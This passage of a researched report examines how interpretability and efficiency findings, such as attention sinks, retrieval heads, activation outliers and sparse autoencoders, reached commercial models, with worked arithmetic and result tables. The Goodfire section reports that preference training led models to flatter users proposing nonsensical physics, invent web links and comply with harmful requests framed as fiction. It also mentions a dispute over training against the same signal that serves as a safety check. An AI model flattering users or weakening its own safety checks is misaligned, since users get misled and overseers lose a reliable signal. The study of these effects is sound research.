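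NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper a best paper award in 2025. The gate was already in use by then. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement says the gate helps eliminate attention sinks and cites the StreamingLLM paper. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by developers of the serving software SGLang, Alibaba has combined gated attention with Gated DeltaNet layers in its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

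### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM treats all heads alike, although some of them need the middle of the text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for those heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to repeat it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model produced that token, the head's strongest attention fell on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies.

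Wu and colleagues found that only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 in the four model families they tested. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's score on the test below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less harm. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up the answer. They suggested that developers could discard most of the cache belonging to the other heads, but left this to future work.

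Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, did it six months later. They used a more direct test than the retrieval score. Each key-value head gets a number α between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of its output:

output = α × (attention to everything) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

DuoAttention keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains only an α value for each attention head, using long texts that contain ten hidden passkeys. One part of the loss keeps the model's final activations close to the original, and another pushes every α towards zero. The training takes a few hours on eight GPUs. Heads whose α stays high need the whole text, so they keep a full cache. The other heads keep only 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones.

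If half the heads in the 16 GiB example keep every token and the other half keep only 320, the first half needs 8 GiB and the second needs 64 KiB × 320 = 20 MiB, for a total of 8.02 GiB. Total memory, including the weights, falls from about 31 GiB to 23 GiB, a factor of 1.35. The factor approaches two only when the cache is much larger than the weights.

Xiao and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B used up to 1.67 times less memory and generated text up to 1.50 times faster with only half of its heads at full memory. Accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 70B with the same setting scored 79.35% on MMLU and 47.1% on programming problems, compared with 79.38% and 47.9% with every head at full memory. The saving is smaller than one would expect if only 5% of heads were retrieval heads. Llama 2 7B needed full memory for a quarter of its heads and Llama 3 8B for half, partly because several heads share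 each key-value head, so if one of them needs distant text, the model must keep the cache for the whole group.

No major released model is known to use DuoAttention. Developers in 2025 and 2026 have saved the same memory by treating some whole layers differently from others, which is simpler to build in from the start. The table shows several of these layouts applied to the example model.

| What the cache keeps for 131,072 tokens | Size |
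|---|---|
| Everything | 16 GiB |
| Everything for half the heads, 320 tokens for the rest (DuoAttention) | 8.02 GiB |
| Everything in half the layers, 128 tokens in the rest (as in gpt-oss) | 8.01 GiB |
| Everything in a quarter of the layers, a fixed-size state in the rest (as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 4 GiB plus the states |
| 1,024 tokens for every head (StreamingLLM) | 0.125 GiB |

OpenAI credits its alternating layers to GPT-3, which came out four years before the retrieval-head paper. Qwen uses the hybrid of attention and recurrent layers described in the previous section. Both layouts fit the finding that some parts of a model need the whole text and others don't, but neither depended on it.

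### Activation outliers

The third saving comes from storing numbers with fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. Halving the bits halves the memory. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the software divides the largest value in a group by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every number to the nearest multiple of that step. For the activations 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 100, the step is 100/127, or about 0.79, so 0.5 and 0.8 both become 0.79. With 4 bits, the step would be about 14, and all three small numbers would become zero. Without the 100, 8 bits would represent the other three almost perfectly.

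*DuQuant* (2024) describes activations in real models that are about 1,000 times as large as the median. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) traces the interest in such values to failed attempts at low-precision storage, and summarises two early remedies. LLM.int8() keeps the few outlier dimensions at higher precision and stores the rest in 8 bits. SmoothQuant divides large activations by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged (100 × 0.02 = 10 × 0.2) but makes the activations easier to round.

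How much these remedies save depends on the model. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) found that Meta's older OPT 6.7B had the highest outliers of the models tested and that successive Llama versions did better, so a newer model may need little special treatment at 8 bits. Quantizing to 4 bits is harder, and *CodeQuant* (2026) still describes outliers as a major obstacle, including in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

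*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outliers exist because they let a model control the size of the other values in an activation. Before each layer, a step called RMSNorm divides every number in the activation by the root of their mean square. This leaves the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but for (1, 1, 1, 100) the divisor is about 50, so the three ordinary values shrink to 0.02. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. For outlier dimensions this weight can be as low as 0.006, against an average near 1, so the outlier itself barely appears in the result.

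If models use outliers to control the scale of their other activations, suppressing the outliers should do harm, and giving the model another way to control scale should make them unnecessary. Both predictions held. Training failed when Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100. When they added a small gate after RMSNorm as well as the attention gate, the largest activation in a two-billion-parameter model fell from about 6,000 to 430, and its prediction error fell slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951. They report a performance drop of 1.2 points with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

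The gate reached a released model within months. Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that combines the gate with a wider residual stream. Training ran without loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error that can waste days of computing), and a separate test identified the gate as a key reason for the new design's stability. The model can also store its residual stream in 8 bits, which smaller peaks should make easier. The Qwen Team says the model needed about a ninth of its predecessor's training compute for similar results, but very little of that saving can come from the gate, since adding the gate alone to an ordinary residual stream reduced prediction error by only 0.002 in one comparison.

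OpenAI's gpt-oss also uses low precision, storing most of its weights at 4.25 bits each. This shrinks the larger model from about 218 GiB at 16 bits to 60.8 GiB, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU. Outlier research contributed less to this saving than it may seem, because the format compresses weights and the extreme values are in activations. It is also unclear whether gpt-oss's learned sinks removed those values. Qiu and colleagues found no extreme values on particular tokens of the text, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the model still relies on them at the first token.

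### Who made the findings, and what counts as interpretability

Researchers at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA developed StreamingLLM because they wanted chatbots that could run indefinitely. They plotted attention weights and tried different cache contents. The earlier observations they cite come from quantization research. Qwen's gate also has a precedent in that field. Qiu and colleagues say its closest forerunner is a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues, who added gates to attention to make models easier to quantize. None of the studies behind the three savings used SAEs.

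Retrieval heads are the only finding here with a clear link to a safety team. Wu and colleagues, who worked at universities, call their study mechanistic interpretability and say it was inspired by Anthropic's induction heads and by CopyNet, a 2016 network that copies words from its input. One of their co-authors, Guangxuan Xiao, later led DuoAttention. This connects Anthropic's paper to a measured saving, but the link between induction heads and retrieval heads is an analogy, and DuoAttention replaced the retrieval score with a method adapted from work on shrinking image networks. Another group had already published a way to choose cache contents for each head in 2023, before the retrieval-head paper.

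Whether interpretability tools give competing developers more capable models depends a good deal on what "interpretability" covers. All three findings qualify under the wide definition used so far because they explain behaviour from a model's internals. By that definition, interpretability has clearly helped competing developers. OpenAI's learned sinks and Qwen's gates are in models that anyone can download.

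A narrower definition requires an account of which components carry out a computation and how. The work on retrieval heads meets this definition, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) builds on it to improve long-context models. The original work on attention sinks probably doesn't, because it showed where attention goes but not how the model directs it there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the mechanism in a small model and found that removing one set of learned offsets from the queries drastically weakened the sink. It appeared more than two years after StreamingLLM and eight months after gpt-oss, so neither depended on that finding. Under this definition, the measured savings are mostly confined to research papers.

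If only tools and findings from safety teams count, the only saving left is DuoAttention, which draws partly on the induction-head paper. Only this narrowest reading matters for capability leakage, which requires that a developer shared the work for safety reasons. The sinks and gates in released models don't meet that requirement. Efficiency researchers made the observations behind them themselves while trying to fix practical problems, so safety teams could not have prevented them by publishing less.

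The wide definition still matters for predicting the effects future publications might have. In about seven months, Qwen's work on outliers went from an explanation to a successful prediction to a component of a large released model. Alibaba's researchers did most of that work, but if a safety team published an equally good explanation of another costly behavior in language models, a competitor could use it just as quickly.

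## Sparse autoencoders in data selection and post-training

Alibaba's Qwen team has also tried to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a practical tool for building models. In April and May 2026, it released a collection of SAEs called Qwen-Scope, under terms that restrict their use. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team used SAEs to compare benchmarks, write training data, add a penalty to fine-tuning and produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. These methods fixed particular faults, in some cases much better than the alternatives the team tried, but did little for general ability. Groups that use SAE features to choose training data, including the Chinese retailer JD.com, have reported broader but smaller gains.

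### What Alibaba released and what it borrowed

Qwen-Scope contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each group has one SAE for every layer of its model, for a total of 544 SAEs. Each SAE has a dictionary of about 32,000 to 128,000 features and keeps the 50 or 100 strongest for each activation. The team trained the SAEs on samples of Alibaba's pretraining data.

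Much of the method came from competitors. Anthropic did some of the early work on SAEs for language models, and OpenAI's 2024 paper popularised the rule of keeping only the k strongest features, an idea that dates from 2013. Alibaba also took a training trick from OpenAI. Many features in a large SAE "die", meaning that they stop activating on any text and waste their place in the dictionary. Ordinary training can't revive them, because a feature that is always zero has no effect on the loss. OpenAI's remedy adds a second term:

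L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the error h − ĥ left by the active features, and ê is a reconstruction of that error from dead features alone. Training now adjusts a dead feature toward any part of the error it could explain. Deng and colleagues credit the OpenAI paper and use the same weight, 1/32. Almost all their SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead features. They also discarded activations with extremely large values, following an open-source SAE library. In two of the Qwen3 models, these large activations appeared mostly at the first token, much like the outliers that make quantization difficult.

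Alibaba therefore almost certainly used a competitor's work. It was also safety work. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, co-wrote the OpenAI paper. It is harder to tell whether Alibaba got better models out of it.

### Comparing benchmarks by the features they activate

Developers test many checkpoints while they build a model, and some of those tests measure nearly the same thing. To find the overlaps, Deng and colleagues run each benchmark question through a model and record which SAE features are active at the last token. They treat a benchmark as redundant if a few of its questions already activate most of the features that the whole set does:

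redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features they activate in total, and c_n is the average share of those features that n randomly chosen questions activate.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, which activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. One question covers two thirds of the three features, two questions cover 8/9 on average, and all three questions cover every feature, so the redundancy is (0.67 + 0.89 + 1) / 3 = 0.85. If the questions activated {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} instead, the redundancy would be (0.33 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.67.

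The team compared this with a direct measure of how closely random subsets of a benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Benchmark size may explain part of this correlation, since both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. Deng and colleagues point to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy, but they don't report how well size alone predicts the direct measure.

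Comparing the SAE features that two benchmarks activate shows whether one covers the other. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that the simpler GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The team suggests that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K. This would reduce testing costs but would not improve the model. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with the similarity of models' scores at 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability. Comparing the questions' text, which the team did not try, might give similar results without an SAE.

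The features can also sort training data. Deng and colleagues flagged an English text as toxic if any of a handful of features activated. This rule scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Features found with a tenth of the labelled examples worked nearly as well. But the study didn't compare the rule with an ordinary trained classifier, which a competitor would otherwise use.

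### Safety data for missing features

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples, and it is hard to collect examples of every kind of harm. Deng and colleagues start from a finding by Anthropic's Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who argued that a model already has a concept of harmful content before post-training, which then connects that concept to refusing. If so, a developer can look for safety concepts that the model has and the training data never touches. The method has four steps:

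1. Run a sample of existing safety data through Qwen3-8B and record which of about 65,000 features at layer 30 it activates.
2. Have a judge model read a description of each feature and score its relevance to safety. The relevant features that no example activates become targets.
3. For each target, have GPT-4 write a direct request and disguised versions of it. GPT-3.5 writes most of the answers, which are refusals for harmful requests and ordinary help for harmless ones.
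4. Keep an example only if it activates its target feature.

The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus different sets of safety data.

| Safety examples added | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
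| 40,000 ordinary | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 synthetic without targets | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 for missing features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

Eight thousand examples, half of them targeting missing features, did almost as well as 120,000 ordinary ones. The row for untargeted synthetic data shows that extra machine-written examples don't produce the gain by themselves.

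Safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of two error rates, and the whole improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The model refused 34.5% of these after training on 8,000 ordinary examples and 20.5% after training on the targeted data, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. The method therefore made the model more helpful but no harder to misuse. This is a commercial gain, because customers dislike needless refusals, although the name "safety accuracy" suggests a gain in safety.

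All the error rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests test sets of about 200 prompts each. With so few prompts, a rate can easily be off by three points, so the change from 22% to 24% may be chance. The drop of 14 points is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts. However, the team reports only one result for each mixture, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Accuracy dips at 40,000 ordinary examples, which is a reason not to trust small differences in this table.

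Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, changed by at most half a point. Adding 8,000 ordinary safety examples lowered the score on GSM8K, a math test, from 79.0 to 73.7, while the targeted mixture lowered it only to 77.0.

The idea of writing data for missing features came from universities. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Alibaba's team cites, applied it to instruction following, reward modelling and two other tasks. The paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between the share of relevant features that a dataset activates and the performance of models trained on it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, training on the paper's 2,000 examples gave a win rate comparable to training on the 300,000 in MAGPIE, an existing dataset.

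### A loss term against switching language

Multilingual models sometimes slip into another language mid-answer. Fine-tuning on good answers does little to prevent this, since the training data contains no switches marked as wrong. Deng and colleagues looked for features that are strong on text in one language and weak on all others. The Chinese feature's value rose over several tokens before a model switched to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction from the activation just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect.

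Steering of this kind has to run at every token for as long as the model is in use. The team wanted a permanent fix, so it added a term to the loss:

L = L_text + λ Σ ReLU(f_s − α)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the training answers. The sum runs over the Chinese features and applies to text in other languages. In each term, f_s is a feature's value before the SAE sets anything to zero, and α is that feature's usual average in the language of the text. If α is −1, a value of 2 adds 3 to the sum and a value of −1.5 adds nothing, so training pushes a Chinese feature down only when it rises above its average. The finished model runs without the SAE.

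The table shows the percentage of answers that contained an unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning | With a simpler penalty | With the SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
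| 8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE loss is clearly the best option in the small model. In the 8B model it still does well on Korean, but Chinese is the most common problem, and there the SAE loss prevents only 4 more switches per 10,000 answers than the simpler penalty. A developer working only with the larger model might not bother with the SAE.

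The team also tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, so it isn't specific to Qwen. Its effect on other abilities looks like noise. In the 8B model, the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 2.4.

### Steered bad examples in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning that Alibaba used, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The size of the push depends on how an answer compares with its group:

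push for answer i = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Deng and colleagues first tried to steer the model towards correct answers to give it better examples to learn from. This failed because steering alone could not produce correct reasoning over several steps. It also risked making the text less fluent, and the model might then have learned to write that way. This is probably the paper's most important result for a competitor, because a reliable way to steer models into correct reasoning would have made them more capable in general.

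Bad answers are easier to produce, and they don't need to read well. The researchers turned to endless repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. This fault rarely occurs during ordinary reinforcement learning, so training has little chance to correct it. To find the responsible features, the researchers compared the first and last occurrences of the same token in looping answers and picked the features whose strength had grown most. Amplifying these features made normal answers loop, and suppressing them made looping rarer.

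The same features were also active during harmless repetition, such as copying out the options of a multiple-choice question, so a penalty like the one against switching language would have damaged a useful ability. Instead, the team had the model write all but one of the answers in each group normally, and the last one with the repetition feature added at every token. The reward model then scored all the answers.

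Suppose all eight answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1. Each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If one answer is instead a steered loop with a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is −2.65 for the loop and +0.38 for each normal answer.

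On about 10,000 prompts kept out of training, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in models of 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The effect on other tests was mixed. The table shows the difference in points between the model trained with steered examples and the one trained without them, with positive numbers where steered examples raised the score.

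| Test | 1.7B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | −0.16 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| Translation (Flores) | +1.62 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | +0.94 | +1.12 | −0.32 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | −1.24 | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.32 | −1.46 | −1.04 |
| Multilingual maths (MGSM) | +5.88 | +1.44 | +4.76 |

Only multilingual maths improved in all three models. The 30B model scored 82.4 on MGSM with steered examples and 77.6 without. MGSM has about 2,500 questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain a gap of nearly five points. Deng and colleagues again report one score per setting, with no error bars in any results table, so random variation between training runs might explain the gap, though this is less likely because all three models improved.

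Even if the maths gain is real, it may come only from fixing the looping. A model stuck in a loop never reaches its final answer, so stopping the loops would raise its score without improving its reasoning. The arithmetic above suggests that the gain could also come from groups in which all the normal answers are correct, where the steered answer creates a training signal that would otherwise be missing. DAPO, the algorithm the team used, normally replaces such groups, but the team had switched this off to keep training steps short and predictable. A script that repeats a sentence could also supply looping answers, and the team reports no comparison with one. Deng and colleagues say that the method does not improve general capability uniformly.

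### Choosing training data with SAE features

Instruction datasets contain many near-duplicates, so a developer can save money by training on a varied subset. SAE features offer one way to measure variety. For *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta trained an SAE with OpenAI's recipe. They sorted the examples by length and went down the list, keeping each one that activated a feature that no example already kept had activated. Llama 2 13B won 19.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on 5,000 examples chosen this way, compared with 5.9% when trained on the 5,000 longest responses.

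Text length explains some of Meta's results, because the number of features a text activates had a correlation of 0.92 with its length. In one instruction-following test, a model trained on 3,000 examples chosen by features scored 43.7, while one trained on the 3,000 longest instructions scored 43.3. The baselines did not include a random sample.

JD.com's researchers supplied the missing controls in November 2026. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, chose 50,000 examples from a public set of 939,000 conversations. They used Qwen3-8B to turn each conversation into one vector and trained a Matryoshka SAE on the vectors. This type of SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so its first 1,024 features capture broad topics and the later ones, up to 16,384, add detail. The method then looks for the set of examples with the highest total of

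(sum of quality × feature strength over the chosen examples)^0.85

added up over all features. The exponent makes repetition less valuable. If every example has a quality and strength of 1, the first one to activate a feature adds 1 to the total and the hundredth adds 0.43. Fixed quotas keep the mix of short and long conversations under control.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B three times on each selection. Each score below is an average of objective test results and a judge model's ratings, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

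| How the 50,000 examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Meta's SAE method | 55.74 ± 0.39 |
| At random, with length quotas | 56.64 ± 0.66 |
| MIG, which uses topic tags written by a language model | 57.30 ± 0.24 |
| H-MSAE with only the most detailed features | 57.54 ± 0.18 |
| By quality score alone, with length quotas | 58.14 ± 0.43 |
| H-MSAE | 58.86 ± 0.13 |

In JD.com's test, Meta's method did no better than random selection, although the test used many more examples and a newer model than Meta's. The full H-MSAE did best, but most of its lead over random selection comes from the quality score, which does not use SAEs. The SAE features add another 0.7 points, and only if the selection uses broad features as well as detailed ones. In the 8B model, H-MSAE's lead over MIG shrank to 0.6 points and came entirely from the judge's ratings.

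The method also chose examples faster than MIG, taking 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU compared with 36 and a half hours. The SAE accounts for about five minutes of the method's time, because it trains on only one vector per conversation.

In JD.com's tests with Qwen3-8B, training on 50,000 random examples gave a higher average score (57.3) than training on all 939,000 (56.5). If a random twentieth of a dataset can match the whole, it is less remarkable that Li and colleagues matched 300,000 examples with 2,000.

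The largest gains come from reinforcement learning on maths problems. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) use SAEs to choose and order the training problems. They first work out how training on each problem would shift a small model along each SAE feature, and drop problems whose effect is weak or repeats a stronger one. They keep the problems that the small model always fails. Then they sort the remaining problems into ten clusters by the features they activate, order each cluster from easy to hard, and fill each training batch mostly from one cluster.

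Jing and colleagues also ran every method three times. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 43% of the problems raised its average on six maths tests from 49.5% to 52.6%, and it reached a fixed level of accuracy in 42% fewer steps. The best method without SAEs, which orders problems by difficulty labels, reached 50.6%. The 7B model improved from 60.0% to 61.9%, but a method that uses raw activations reached 61.4% on that model, only half a point less than the SAE method. Even so, no other result in this section combines repeated runs, strong baselines and a gain in a general skill like mathematics.

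The newest results for very small datasets are weaker. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) used SAEs to choose 100 training examples, favouring those that strongly express a dataset's most prominent features. Qwen3 8B trained on these examples won 13.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 12.0% with random examples and 14.8% and 15.6% with two selection methods that don't use SAEs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE method came first, but its win rate was 0.95% on 300 prompts, or about three wins. For both models, training on the full dataset gave the best scores on standard benchmarks.

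The features that guided this selection were hardly concepts. The same four ranked highest in both datasets. One had no description, and the others had labels such as "possessive 's" and "numbers after quotes". When this kind of selection works, it may not require anyone to understand the features. If so, the SAE is serving more as a way to compress data than as an interpretability tool.

Individual features are also hard to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference, and in one trained on 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAEs trained on less data rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference. This is a problem for Alibaba's safety data,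 since a different SAE could produce a different list of missing features. It matters less for methods that only measure variety. When Meta's team replaced its own SAE with one trained on Google's Gemma, its scores with 3,000 examples barely changed.

### What carries over to competitors and larger models

A trained SAE is specific to one model, but the data it selects is ordinary text that any model can learn from. Swift and Psounis used an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 3, to choose data for models from Meta and Alibaba. Jing and colleagues used SAEs for two small models to arrange the data for a larger one. A published SAE can therefore help developers who never use the model it was trained on, but the help is probably small. JD.com could train its own SAE in minutes, so the published idea helped it more than a published SAE would have.

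Cui and colleagues measured the contribution of the Matryoshka SAE, which interpretability researchers including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published in 2025 to get cleaner features. Using broad and detailed features together raised the score by 1.2 points in the 4B model and 0.9 points in the 8B model, compared with using detailed features alone. This is a clear case, backed by repeated runs, of a commercial developer gaining from a specific interpretability result. Ordinary clustering at several levels of detail might have worked as well, but nobody has tested that.

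Most of these gains get smaller as models grow. The SAE loss removed 73% of switches to Chinese in Alibaba's 1.7B model and 31% in its 8B model, and the Tsinghua method's improvement fell from 3.1 points to 1.9. Alibaba's maths scores are an exception, and Meta's gains were larger in its larger models. The biggest model in any of these experiments has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The leading companies' models are probably far larger, and they have had much more post-training, which may already have removed faults like looping.

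Deng and colleagues do not name any released Qwen model trained with these methods, but Alibaba can adopt its researchers' ideas quickly when they work, as it did with gated attention. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made SAEs a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results of its own. Alibaba's continued investment suggests that it sees more promise in SAEs than DeepMind's team does, at least for finding and fixing rare faults.

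## Probes and features as training signals

Alibaba's team began with faults it already knew about, such as looping and switching language. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, wants a general way to control what a model learns. Its approach, which it calls intentional design, is to use a model's internals to predict what a piece of training data will teach, then change what the model learns from it. In Goodfire's experiments, such methods reduced false statements and strengthened safeguards that ordinary training had weakened, usually with a modest drop in benchmark scores. None of them made a model more capable overall. The methods also led to a dispute over whether developers can train on a signal and still use it as a safety check.

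### Choosing what a model learns

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explains the idea with the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. In ordinary training, a developer has to accept both changes or neither.

Goodfire separates the lessons with an SAE. Training computes a gradient g at each token, which shows how a small change in the activation would change the loss. For a feature with direction d and strength z, the company calculates

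influence = average over tokens of z × (d·g)

Suppose a "sailor talk" feature has a strength of 2 and d·g is −0.3 at every token. Its influence is −0.6, which means more sailor talk would lower the loss, so training will encourage it. If an "addition" feature has a strength of 5 and d·g is −0.1, its influence is −0.5, so training on this text would encourage sailor talk slightly more than addition.

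Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the data still rewards pirate-speak and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's rule is to change what training rewards rather than "fight backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). McGrath also concedes that a developer could fix the pirate example without interpretability, for instance by generating maths answers in plain English. Intentional design is worth the trouble only if it finds lessons that nobody expected or removes them with less effort.

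### Predicting what preference data will teach

Developers often post-train a model on preference data, which consists of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model also learns whatever else tends to separate the two, such as length or emojis.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to find these side lessons before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the full method. They run an SAE on both answers and score each feature +1 if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They then group related features, group similar examples, and compute

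signal = average score inside a group of examples − average score in the rest of the dataset

The subtraction matters because preferred answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. Suppose refusal features average −0.40 on prompts that present a crime as fiction and +0.05 on other prompts. The signal is then −0.45, so training should make the model less likely to refuse prompts that present a crime as fiction.

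The team tested this on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs that the nonprofit Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test was fairly easy, since the team used the same SAE to predict and measure the changes, and took the prompts from Dolci.

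Even so, the method found real problems. DPO on Dolci raised general benchmark scores but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request framed as fiction. The method also found learned behaviors that few people would think to test for. The trained model invented web links on sensitive topics, flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics, and readily wrote stories in which characters' flatulence kills fish.

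Goodfire argues that an SAE measures what a model will learn from data, whereas having another language model read the data yields only a guess, but the main experiments don't compare the two. In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues, based in China and Singapore, proposed a different method, which averages a model's activations on candidate data and adds the average to the model's activations as it runs, to reveal biases that training on the data might cause. A developer who wants such predictions therefore doesn't depend on Goodfire's publications.

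To fix a problem, Bhalla and colleagues can filter the data, change the prompts, steer the model during training or correct the reward. The last method, reward shaping, uses

r' = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose an answer full of emojis has a reward of 2.0 and an emoji score of 0.8, while a plain one has 1.5 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1.2 and 1.4, so the emojis no longer give the first answer the advantage.

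Across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's benchmark gain. Narrow behaviours were harder to change. Of the four the team tried to suppress, including the physics flattery, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they didn't return to their earlier level. It was also hard to change one element of style without changing others. Training against bold text, for example, tended to reduce tables and emojis too. SAE features caused fewer of these side effects than other tools but also removed less of the formatting.

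According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire was able to trace the weakened safeguards because Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. Any developer has these materials for its own models, so a competitor could use the method privately.

### Steering a model while it trains

Safety researchers had already proposed two ways to change activations during fine-tuning, and McGrath's essay names both as inspirations. The first uses persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of a trait. Like the refusal direction described earlier, a persona vector v is the difference between two average activations, one over answers that show the trait and one over answers that don't. Researchers compute it at several layers and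 keep the version that steers the model best. Ordinary steering subtracts v from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait, whereas preventative steering adds v while the model trains on data that might teach the trait. Because v already supplies the trait, the model can fit the data without changing its parameters to produce the trait, and the developer removes v after training.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), deletes the concept instead. If d is a unit vector for an unwanted concept, the standard way to remove it is

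h' = h − (d·h)d

In the earlier "Ctrl" example, deleting the "keyboard key" direction changes the activation from (2.10, 3.06, 4.08, 1.10) to (0, 3.06, 4.08, 1.10). The model has to learn from the data without using it.

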